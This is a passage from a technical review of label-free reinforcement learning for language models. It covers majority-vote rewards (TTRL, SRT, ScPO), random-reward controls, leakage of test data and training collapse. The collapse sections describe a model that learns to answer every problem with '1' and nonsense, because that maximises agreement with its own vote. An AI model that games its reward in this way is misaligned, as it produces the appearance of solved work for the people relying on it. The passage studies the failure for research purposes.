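| ScPO | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Pairs from the true answers | 64.3% | 72.6% |

ScPO came within half a point of training on the true answers. Training with the external reward model gained less than half as much as ScPO, even though it used the same starting model and a similar loss, and the reward model's developers had trained it on data from GSM8K. The choice of signal therefore mattered in this experiment. On MATH, two rounds of ScPO raised accuracy from 14.5% to 19.7%, again within a point of training on the true answers.

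The training pairs needed no labels, but the researchers set aside about 800 labelled problems from each dataset to choose settings and decide which version of the model to keep. A user with no labels would have to make these choices without known answers to check them against.

The ScPO researchers also tried ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles where each answer is a whole table, so responses rarely matched exactly. In the first round, they had to sample 16 responses and accept a winner with only two votes. Even so, the share of puzzles that Llama-3 8B Instruct solved rose by 6.5 percentage points.

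### TTRL: a new vote at every step

In LMSI and ScPO, labels stay fixed for a whole round of training. In TTRL, the model votes again each time a question comes up. Zuo and colleagues use this procedure:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program picks 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, or 0 if it does not.
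4. GRPO updates the model, and the updated model casts the next votes.

The model trains on the test questions themselves, without the answers. It goes through the 500 problems of MATH-500 ten times, the AMC problems (from an American school competition) 30 times, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, 80 times. The scores below therefore show how well a model adapts to questions it can practise on. They are average accuracies in percent before and after training. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

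| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

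TTRL produced large gains in mathematics but small ones in science, where one of the five models got slightly worse. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much with TTRL as it did when trained on the test's true answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so the model learned more than an answer to each practice question.

TTRL is sensitive to its settings. On AIME 2024, runs with an unsuitable temperature or batch size failed, and the model's output stayed highly random throughout.

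### How a model can beat its own first vote

A model that learned to reproduce a fixed set of votes perfectly would be exactly as accurate on those questions as the votes. Models trained with TTRL exceeded the accuracy of their initial votes. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote over 16 responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its initial majority vote, taken over 64 responses, on every benchmark in the comparison.

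This is possible because questions share skills and the labels can change. Suppose that of ten rollouts, three give the same wrong answer, two are correct and five each give a different wrong answer. Training on this question alone would reinforce the most common wrong answer. But the model also trains on questions where the vote is right, which may teach it to carry a calculation through or to write its answer where the extractor looks for it. If these skills turn two of the five scattered errors into correct answers, the correct answer wins the next vote by four to three, and training rewards it from then on. In the AMC run, the accuracy of the vote rose along with the accuracy of single responses.

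A wrong answer is harder to outvote when it leads by a wide margin. If most rollouts contain the same mistake, training may reinforce it before the model's improvement elsewhere can change the vote. The gains can also reverse in longer runs. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that majority-vote training improved a model at first, then rapidly made it worse as the voted labels became less accurate.

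### Why wrong labels can give mostly right rewards

On AIME 2024, the initial majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rollouts received the same reward that the true answer would have given them. Zuo and colleagues call the cause a "lucky hit". When the majority answer is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0.

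If three of ten rollouts share a wrong answer, one is correct and the other six each give a different wrong answer, the shared wrong answer becomes the label.

| | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with the shared wrong answer | 1 | 0 | +1.53 | −0.33 |
| One correct | 0 | 1 | −0.65 | +3.00 |
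| Six scattered errors | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.33 |

The label is false, but six of the ten rewards are right. More generally, let $L$ be the label accuracy. On questions with a false label, let $s$ be the average share of rollouts that end in either the false winner or the true answer. These are the only rollouts with wrong rewards, so the reward accuracy is

$$R = 1 - (1-L)\,s$$

With $L = 0.37$ and $R = 0.92$, $s$ must be about 0.13. The false winners and the true answers together made up only about one rollout in eight because the model's errors were scattered. This is consistent with the most common answer accounting for only 16.6% of all predictions in the same experiment.

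However, reward accuracy makes the signal look better than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially solved 12.9% of these problems, so a reward of 0 for every rollout would be about 87% accurate and would teach the model nothing. When the vote is wrong, the advantages in the table show that training correctly discourages the six scattered errors, but it also discourages the correct response and encourages only the three responses with the shared mistake. The 92% reward accuracy therefore cannot by itself explain why TTRL works. A better explanation is that training on questions with correct votes also improves the model on the other questions, as Wilson and colleagues found when they measured combined updates.

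### Rewards from a coin toss

A rise in accuracy after training does not show that the vote caused it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the true answers with progressively worse reward signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a separate set of maths problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Signal | A response gets reward 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
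|---|---|---|
| True answers | its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the initial model's vote | +27.1 |
| False labels | its answer matches a vote known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced a gain of 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1 points gained with true answers. Majority voting gained 27.1 points, so if the effects simply add up, only 5.7 of those points depended on the votes. True answers added only 7.7 points more than the coin toss, so by the same calculation the votes provided about three quarters of the extra benefit that correct labels could bring.

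Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. Random rewards push each response up as often as down, so the pushes cancel out on average while the probability stays within this range. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, GRPO ignores pushes that would move it further and counts only those that would bring it back.

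For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so the net effect is to raise the token's probability. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the gain disappeared from their main run, and in repeated runs accuracy rose or fell by chance.

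This model often writes Python code in its answers, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

The researchers also brought this habit out without training, by making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit helps only a model that is good at it.

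### Test questions in the training data

Another explanation is that the Qwen models' training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. When one prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model of the same size, reproduced the rest of the question exactly, which was about powers of 2, and solved it.

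Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems. It completed none from AIME 2025 or from a version of LiveMathBench released after the model. All three mathematics benchmarks in the TTRL experiments therefore show signs of leakage. If a model has memorised an answer but does not always recall it, voting can select that answer and training can make recall more reliable without improving the model's reasoning.

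To test the rewards on problems that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that leaked data explains the gains from random rewards. But long decimal arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in other ways. Writing code without running it may help less with arithmetic, in which case random rewards would fail there even if leakage had played no part in the gains on MATH-500.

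Low starting scores probably inflated some gains too. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent progress on MATH-500 only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the coin-toss experiment by the same researchers, a meaningless prompt alone improved this model's result by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt.

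The TTRL results show a similar sign. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Mathematical difficulty cannot explain why it did worse on the easier problems. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. A good part of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its responses within the limit.

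### Results on other models

If the gains came only from Qwen's habits and memory, they should disappear in other model families, and Shao and colleagues found that they often did. Two OLMo models gained significantly only from true answers. They also reran TTRL on ten models, and it worked consistently on the Qwen models but often brought no gain on the others.

Other experiments contradict this. Zuo and colleagues report gains on MATH-500 for every non-Qwen model they tried, including Mistral-Nemo (40.8% to 51.0%) and DeepSeek-Math-7B (42.3% to 52.4%). *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a rerun in which TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.1% to 62.9% on the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards and false labels did little for this model or made it worse, and the base version showed little sign of having memorised the test. These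 results are good evidence that the vote supplies useful information, although they come from separate experiments with different settings.

The same rerun included AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so leakage cannot explain that model's improvement from 3.1% to 9.9%. But on 30 problems the gain amounts to about two more solved, and the experiment had no run with random rewards for comparison. When Shao and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards other than the true answers, its score on AIME 2025 changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

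Some of these doubts do not apply to LMSI and ScPO, whose main experiments used PaLM and Llama, tested them on separate questions, and did not involve GRPO's clipping. But they also had no random control, so better formatting may account for part of their gains.

Later research suggests that random rewards can improve models other than Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the score of a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts contained only an instruction to solve a maths problem and a string of random tokens in place of the problem. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because the prompts contained no real problems, training could not have reinforced memorised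 solutions to them, so it must have brought out some more general behaviour that the models already had.

Researchers still dispute why random rewards can help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping. Whether random rewards help seems to depend on the exact model and prompt, so a result from one experiment is a poor control for another. The version of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, recommends that every study include random rewards as a control.

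### What later methods change in the vote

Most successors keep TTRL's loop and change how it turns answers into rewards. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model reword a test question, keeping its meaning, only if the winning answer has between 12.5% and 87.5% of the votes. This excludes questions that are too easy or too hard. The model then trains on a separate vote for each wording and on one vote that pools the responses to all of them. A mistake that depends on a particular wording should lose support in the pooled vote.

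On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B went from 10.0% to 26.7% with TTRL and to 36.7% with TTVS. Switching from TTRL to TTVS helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less on MATH-500, raising its score from 77.6% to 79.4%. Rewording a question does not help when the model makes the same mistake on every version of it. The prompt for new wordings also includes the winning answer, so a false label could influence the questions that are supposed to test it.

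SCOPE, which Wang and colleagues introduced alongside their rerun of TTRL, gives more weight to responses in which the model was confident at each step. An answer with two high-confidence votes can beat one with three low-confidence votes. SCOPE also assigns separate labels to subgroups of responses, so that training does not depend on a single winning answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 52.7% with SCOPE, compared with 47.1% with TTRL, but on MATH-500 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with SCOPE than with TTRL.

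Other methods change which votes count. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that very common answers are mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, and recommends relying less on those in between. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if a strong majority of responses agree on it, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers, because using only the most common answer discards information from the other responses. All three depend on the model's own output, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking answers with a tool, so a popular answer can lose if it fails the check.

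## What happens when majority-vote training runs long

TTRL trains a model on the few dozen or few hundred problems in a test. To replace human labels more widely, majority voting would have to work on thousands of problems, and for as long as training with correct answers stays useful. When researchers tried this, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with correct answers, but later fell while the reward from the vote kept rising.

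### Self-Rewarded Training on three sets of problems

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) at about the same time as TTRL, and SRT uses the same reward. Each training step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts each. The researchers replaced GRPO with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other rollouts for the same problem. For Henry's bike trip, the six rollouts ending in 25 would get an advantage of +0.44 and the other four −0.67. Training also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

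Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, on 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition mathematics website. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, so the results show how well training carried over to new problems.

On the MATH and AIME problems, SRT nearly matched training on the true answers. On DAPO it kept pace at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly. SRT's peak accuracy there was about 75% of that run's final accuracy. On all three sets, SRT's peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. Some of that gain may have little to do with the votes, because random rewards also improved this model, and the SRT experiments did not include a random-reward control.

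The better results on MATH and AIME may be partly due to when training stopped. At 16 problems per step, ten passes through the AIME problems take about 570 steps, which is roughly when the DAPO run peaked. The MATH run also collapsed when it continued past two passes, or about 1,500 steps. The DAPO run peaked about halfway through its first pass, which takes almost 1,100 steps, so repeated practice on the same problems cannot explain its decline. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and had mixed results on AIME.

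### What the collapsed model wrote

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with 1 and a few incoherent tokens. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2,023 that are divisible by 5. Before training, the model began by working out that each square root must be a multiple of 5 and at most 44, which leads to the correct answer, 8. After training, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

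This behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because if all 32 rollouts end in 1, they all match the vote. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward depends only on agreement, so a model that ignores the question can score as well as one that solves it. On hard problems, ignoring the question may also be easier to learn than solving it.

When accuracy began to fall, the reward from the vote jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved. The text before the answer became almost random as the answers became identical. In similar experiments by He and colleagues, the randomness of the output fell during training instead, so randomness is not a dependable warning sign.

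### Five self-made rewards and how they fail

He et al. compared majority voting with four certainty-based rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with GRPO and tuned the settings separately for each reward. In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token it generated there.

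| Reward | Formula | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 if the answer matches the vote, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |

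Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from $U$, the distribution in which every token in the vocabulary is equally probable. The entropy $H(p_t)$ is low when a few candidates have most of the probability, and the minus sign turns low entropy into a high reward. Despite its name, the trajectory-level entropy reward is the average log-probability of the chosen tokens. The probability reward is the product of those tokens' probabilities.

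Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 20 tokens has a total probability of about 0.12, and one of 200 tokens about $7\times10^{-10}$, so training pushes the model towards overly brief answers. The average log-probability is −0.105 for both responses, but repetition can raise it. If the longer response repeats itself for another 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, its average rises to −0.058. Both entropy-based rewards led the model to pad its responses with repetition. He et al. suggest that averaging over length would reduce the probability reward's bias towards brevity. That is probably right, but their own results show that the model can become repetitive instead.

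Majority voting depends only on final answers, so it does not directly favour short or repetitive text. Early in training, models trained with the vote did as well as or better than models trained with true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Training with either voting or self-certainty did not collapse during the first pass through the problems. When training with the vote continued, the reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell.

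### Settings that delay the collapse

Outdated votes were especially harmful. Each step collected rollouts for 64 problems, and the model could learn from all of them in one update or split them across several. When they were split, the later updates relied on votes from before the model changed. With one problem per update, the model collapsed within 20 steps. A single update on all 64 problems was the most stable.

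Training also collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass with eight or fewer. According to He and colleagues, this is because a larger vote reinforces the majority answer more strongly. By contrast, Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts in their study of how reliable voted labels are, and found that more rollouts made training steadier. They trained on AMC, a small set of problems, where collapse is less likely, so their experiment may show only the benefit of less random labels.

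A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the settings that had worked best, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that tuning can change when a run collapses but can't prevent it. The evidence is weaker for training on self-certainty, which did not collapse with any number of rollouts they tried but also hardly improved the model.

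### Training on one problem at a time

Average scores do not show whether training corrects wrong answers or only makes the model surer of the answers it already gives. He and colleagues therefore trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, going over the problem 100 times. The reward was the average log-probability, not the vote. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident, but its answer stayed right or wrong as before. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

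Training on one problem could also change the answers to others. He et al. chose six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one alone, and tested it on two other problems. Both test answers changed from wrong to right. However, the answers to these two problems had also become right when the model trained on them directly, so it already tended to assign high probability to their correct solutions. Making probable responses more probable was enough to produce those solutions, so the wrong answers in training need not have taught the model any mathematics.

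### Why small training sets stay stable

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He et al. ran majority-vote training on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, and runs on 512 or more collapsed. Across three repetitions, the run with 32 problems never collapsed and the run with 512 always did. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved the score on AIME 2024.

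A small training run did not collapse even though its labels were mostly wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the most common answer was right on one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. This experiment had no random-reward control either.

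They suggest the cause is local overfitting, in which a model trained on few problems memorises an answer to each one without changing much else. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the original model of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. But they measured the divergence on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model changed on other problems, and the gains on AIME and AMC mean that it did change on some of those.

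A more direct test would measure the divergence on problems outside the training set. It would also compare runs after the same number of passes through their training sets, because the existing experiment trained the model on each of the 32 problems 600 times but on most of the 16,384 only once.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training on a small set effectively stops on its own. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gives the same answer in nearly every rollout, so the advantages approach zero and there is little left to learn. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement, which it can eventually reach through a shortcut such as always answering 1.

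Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical account of this difference. Some changes to a model affect the answer to one problem, while others push the answers to all problems in the same direction, such as a general preference for the number 1. In Ding's simplified version, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers. The log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$ are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. On average, training changes the log-odds at the rate

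$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $F(z_i)$ is the push from the vote on problem $i$ towards that problem's majority answer, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes the model settle on each problem's own answer. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all problems together and does not weaken with $N$.

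If half the problems lean each way, their pushes cancel at first. But suppose that chance shifts all of them slightly towards the first answer. For a vote of three rollouts, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. This push grows as the leading answer becomes more probable, up to about 79%, and then shrinks. While problems are undecided, the shift therefore strengthens the push from those that lean towards the first answer and weakens the opposing push from the rest. The shift grows until the problems make up their minds, so to speak, which takes longer when there are more of them. The number of problems above which they all end up with the same answer is roughly

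$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance shift, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts this critical number to about a quarter.

Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, which had to compare two sums of three digits. With a design that removed the shared direction, the network never collapsed. Adding the direction back made it collapse again. In the ordinary design, collapse was more common when there were more training problems and when the starting model was less certain. This is good evidence that the mechanism can cause collapse, but the theory did not predict collapse accurately. Its best predictions matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and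 describes doing so as the most important next step.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They selected these either by the model's true accuracy or by the share of rollouts that gave its majority answer, which requires no labels. The model did not collapse in three passes, and it did about as well as when trained with true answers on the full set. The number of problems alone cannot explain this, because He and colleagues' smaller model collapsed on a set less than a tenth the size. The result is consistent with Ding's theory, in which problems resist a shared shift when the model mostly favours one answer from the start, as it does on easy problems.

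Some evidence of a shared direction also comes from a pretrained model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and compared the errors that wrong votes introduced at nine successive steps. The average cosine between these errors was 0.030, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for the updates from true answers. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than they would by chance. Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to build up when a model revisits the same problems, which is hard to reconcile with the stable runs on 32 problems.

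Majority-vote training can still fail when the training set is small. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where almost all of the model's majority answers were wrong. The share of rollouts giving the most common answer approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also used the collapse to estimate how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. By then, nearly all rollouts must give the majority's wrong answer, since other wrong answers would correctly get no reward.

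With settings that speed up the collapse, seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer generally gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true answers. The number of steps correlated more strongly with these gains than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k is also less useful on multiple-choice questions, where it approaches 100% because enough guesses will include the right letter. Full training with true answers took 5.6 times as many tokens as measuring the collapse.

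The measure needs labels, although He and colleagues describe it as requiring none, because their definition uses reward accuracy. Nobody can compute that without the true answers, even if training does not use them. A sharp rise in KL divergence might serve as a substitute, but it would need its own test. Seven models are also a small sample. The measure does not simply track ability, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than the larger Qwen3-4B-Base.

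### Stopping before the collapse

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or ending training when accuracy on a small set of labelled problems peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, to find this peak. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every benchmark, so the stopping point chosen on the held-out problems was close to the best one for all of them. Early stopping preserves the gains made before the peak but does not lead to further improvement.

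The reward alone is a poor guide to when to stop training. On the easiest third of DAPO, it quickly settled at around 0.9 without harm, while on the full set it jumped as the model collapsed. KL divergence was more informative because it stayed much lower in the stable run, but by the time it rises sharply, the collapse has already begun.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried setting the labels before training, using votes from the original model. This made training more stable and gave similar accuracy to SRT. Always answering 1 no longer earns the full reward, because the model cannot change the labels. However, Wilson and colleagues found that although votes from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, they produced far less of the update that true answers would have given.

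A few true answers can also go into training itself. *When Self-Belief Misleads* replaced voted labels with true ones, mainly on problems where the vote was wrong, and this substantially reduced collapse across several models and tasks. The most effective way of choosing those problems required already knowing the true answers, so a user without them would need another way to find the wrong votes.

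## Why training locks in the first majority

Each update on a problem makes the leading answer more probable, and so more likely to win the next vote. If nothing else changes the model's answers, the first winner keeps winning, whether or not it is correct. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name *sharpening* for training that uses a model's own judgement to concentrate probability on its best responses. Such training adds no new information, but it can let the model achieve with one response what previously took many samples. Work by He and colleagues applies this idea to majority voting and analyses what happens to the leading answer.

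### How one update changes the odds

The objective balances the reward against drift from a reference model. For one prompt, it is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_k)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\pi_k$ is the model at step $k$, which also serves as the reference. The KL divergence measures how far a candidate model $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_k$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

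To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution $\pi^*(y) = \pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

In majority voting, the reward is 1 for responses with the leading answer and 0 for the rest. The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. If $p$ is the leading answer's share before the update and $p^*$ its share at the optimum,

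$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each update multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 2.72, whether or not that answer is correct. A majority answer with a share of 0.40 has odds of 0.67. One update raises the odds to 1.81, which is a share of 0.64, and the next two raise the share to 0.83 and 0.93. If the correct answer was a different one with a share of 0.30, its share would fall to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03.

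The share grows faster when $\beta$ is smaller. The first update would raise it from 0.40 to only 0.45 with $\beta = 5$, but to above 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Responses that share an answer keep their relative probabilities. If a model reaches 25 miles for Henry's bike trip by two lines of reasoning, one twice as probable as the other, it is still twice as probable after the update. In theory, then, voting narrows the range of answers but not the range of reasoning that leads to the winning answer. The certainty-based reward that Fu and colleagues analysed also favours the most probable wording.

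### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when training repeats this update, on two stated assumptions:

1. The same answer wins the vote at every step.
2. Its share rises at every step.

The paper concludes that the first majority answer's share of responses approaches 1 geometrically. At each step, the share left for all other answers is multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 0.37 for $\beta = 1$. The final model gives only the original model's responses that end in the first majority answer, in their original relative proportions.

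If every update reaches the optimum, the stated rate holds, but only in the limit. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the other answers start with 0.60 of the probability, which falls to 0.36, 0.17 and then 0.07. The ratios of successive values are 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, and they approach 0.37.

Real training moves only part of the way to the optimum before the next vote, so the winning answer's share can keep rising without approaching 1. Suppose the share goes from 0.40 to 0.45, then to 0.475 and 0.4875, with each rise half as large as the one before. The same answer keeps winning because the rest of the probability is spread over many others. No step overshoots the optimum, but the share never exceeds 0.50.

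The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, which closes this gap. Each update must cover at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance between the current share and the optimal one. The share then does converge to 1, but more slowly. If every update covers exactly that fraction, the factor for the other answers approaches

$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is 0.94, so the other answers lose about 6% of their remaining share per step, not 63%. The proof also treats this factor as an upper limit before convergence is nearly complete, which is a mistake, because progress is slower while the leading share is small. A limit that holds at every step uses the starting share $p_0$:

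$$1-\eta\,\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_0}{1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_0}$$

For $p_0 = 0.40$ this gives 0.96. The mistake affects the speed of convergence but not the conclusion that the share reaches 1.

### Small steps and sampled votes

Even the stronger assumption may not describe real training. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses training on one problem as a continuous series of very small steps. The basic form of policy gradient changes an answer's score in proportion to the answer's current probability. With two answers and a reward of 1 for the leader, the leader's share $p$ therefore rises at a speed proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$.

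As the share rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its distance to 1 shrinks tenfold, but its growth slows more than 80-fold. Geometric convergence would allow at most a tenfold slowdown. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the slowdown to about 27-fold, which is above that limit. The share still approaches 1, but each step covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance. Optimisers that rescale the updates, such as Adam, could speed up convergence.

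Lock-in does not depend on the geometric rate. Hwang and Hwang prove that when the reward is based on how often rollouts agree, the initially most probable answer ends up in the lead from almost every starting point, unless training also pushes strongly enough towards varied answers.

He and colleagues also tested their assumptions by training a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The leading answer never changed in 50 steps, and its share of the rollouts rose at each of the first ten. On one problem, its share grew from 6.6% at the start to 99.0% at the end. Between steps 20 and 50, the combined share of all other answers shrank by an average of 8% to 12% per step, depending on the problem.

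This is good evidence that a small lead can grow into near-certainty when a model trains on one problem, though it is weaker evidence for the first assumption in ordinary training. Chance rarely changes the winner with 1,024 rollouts, but it can do so more easily with the eight used in the main experiments.

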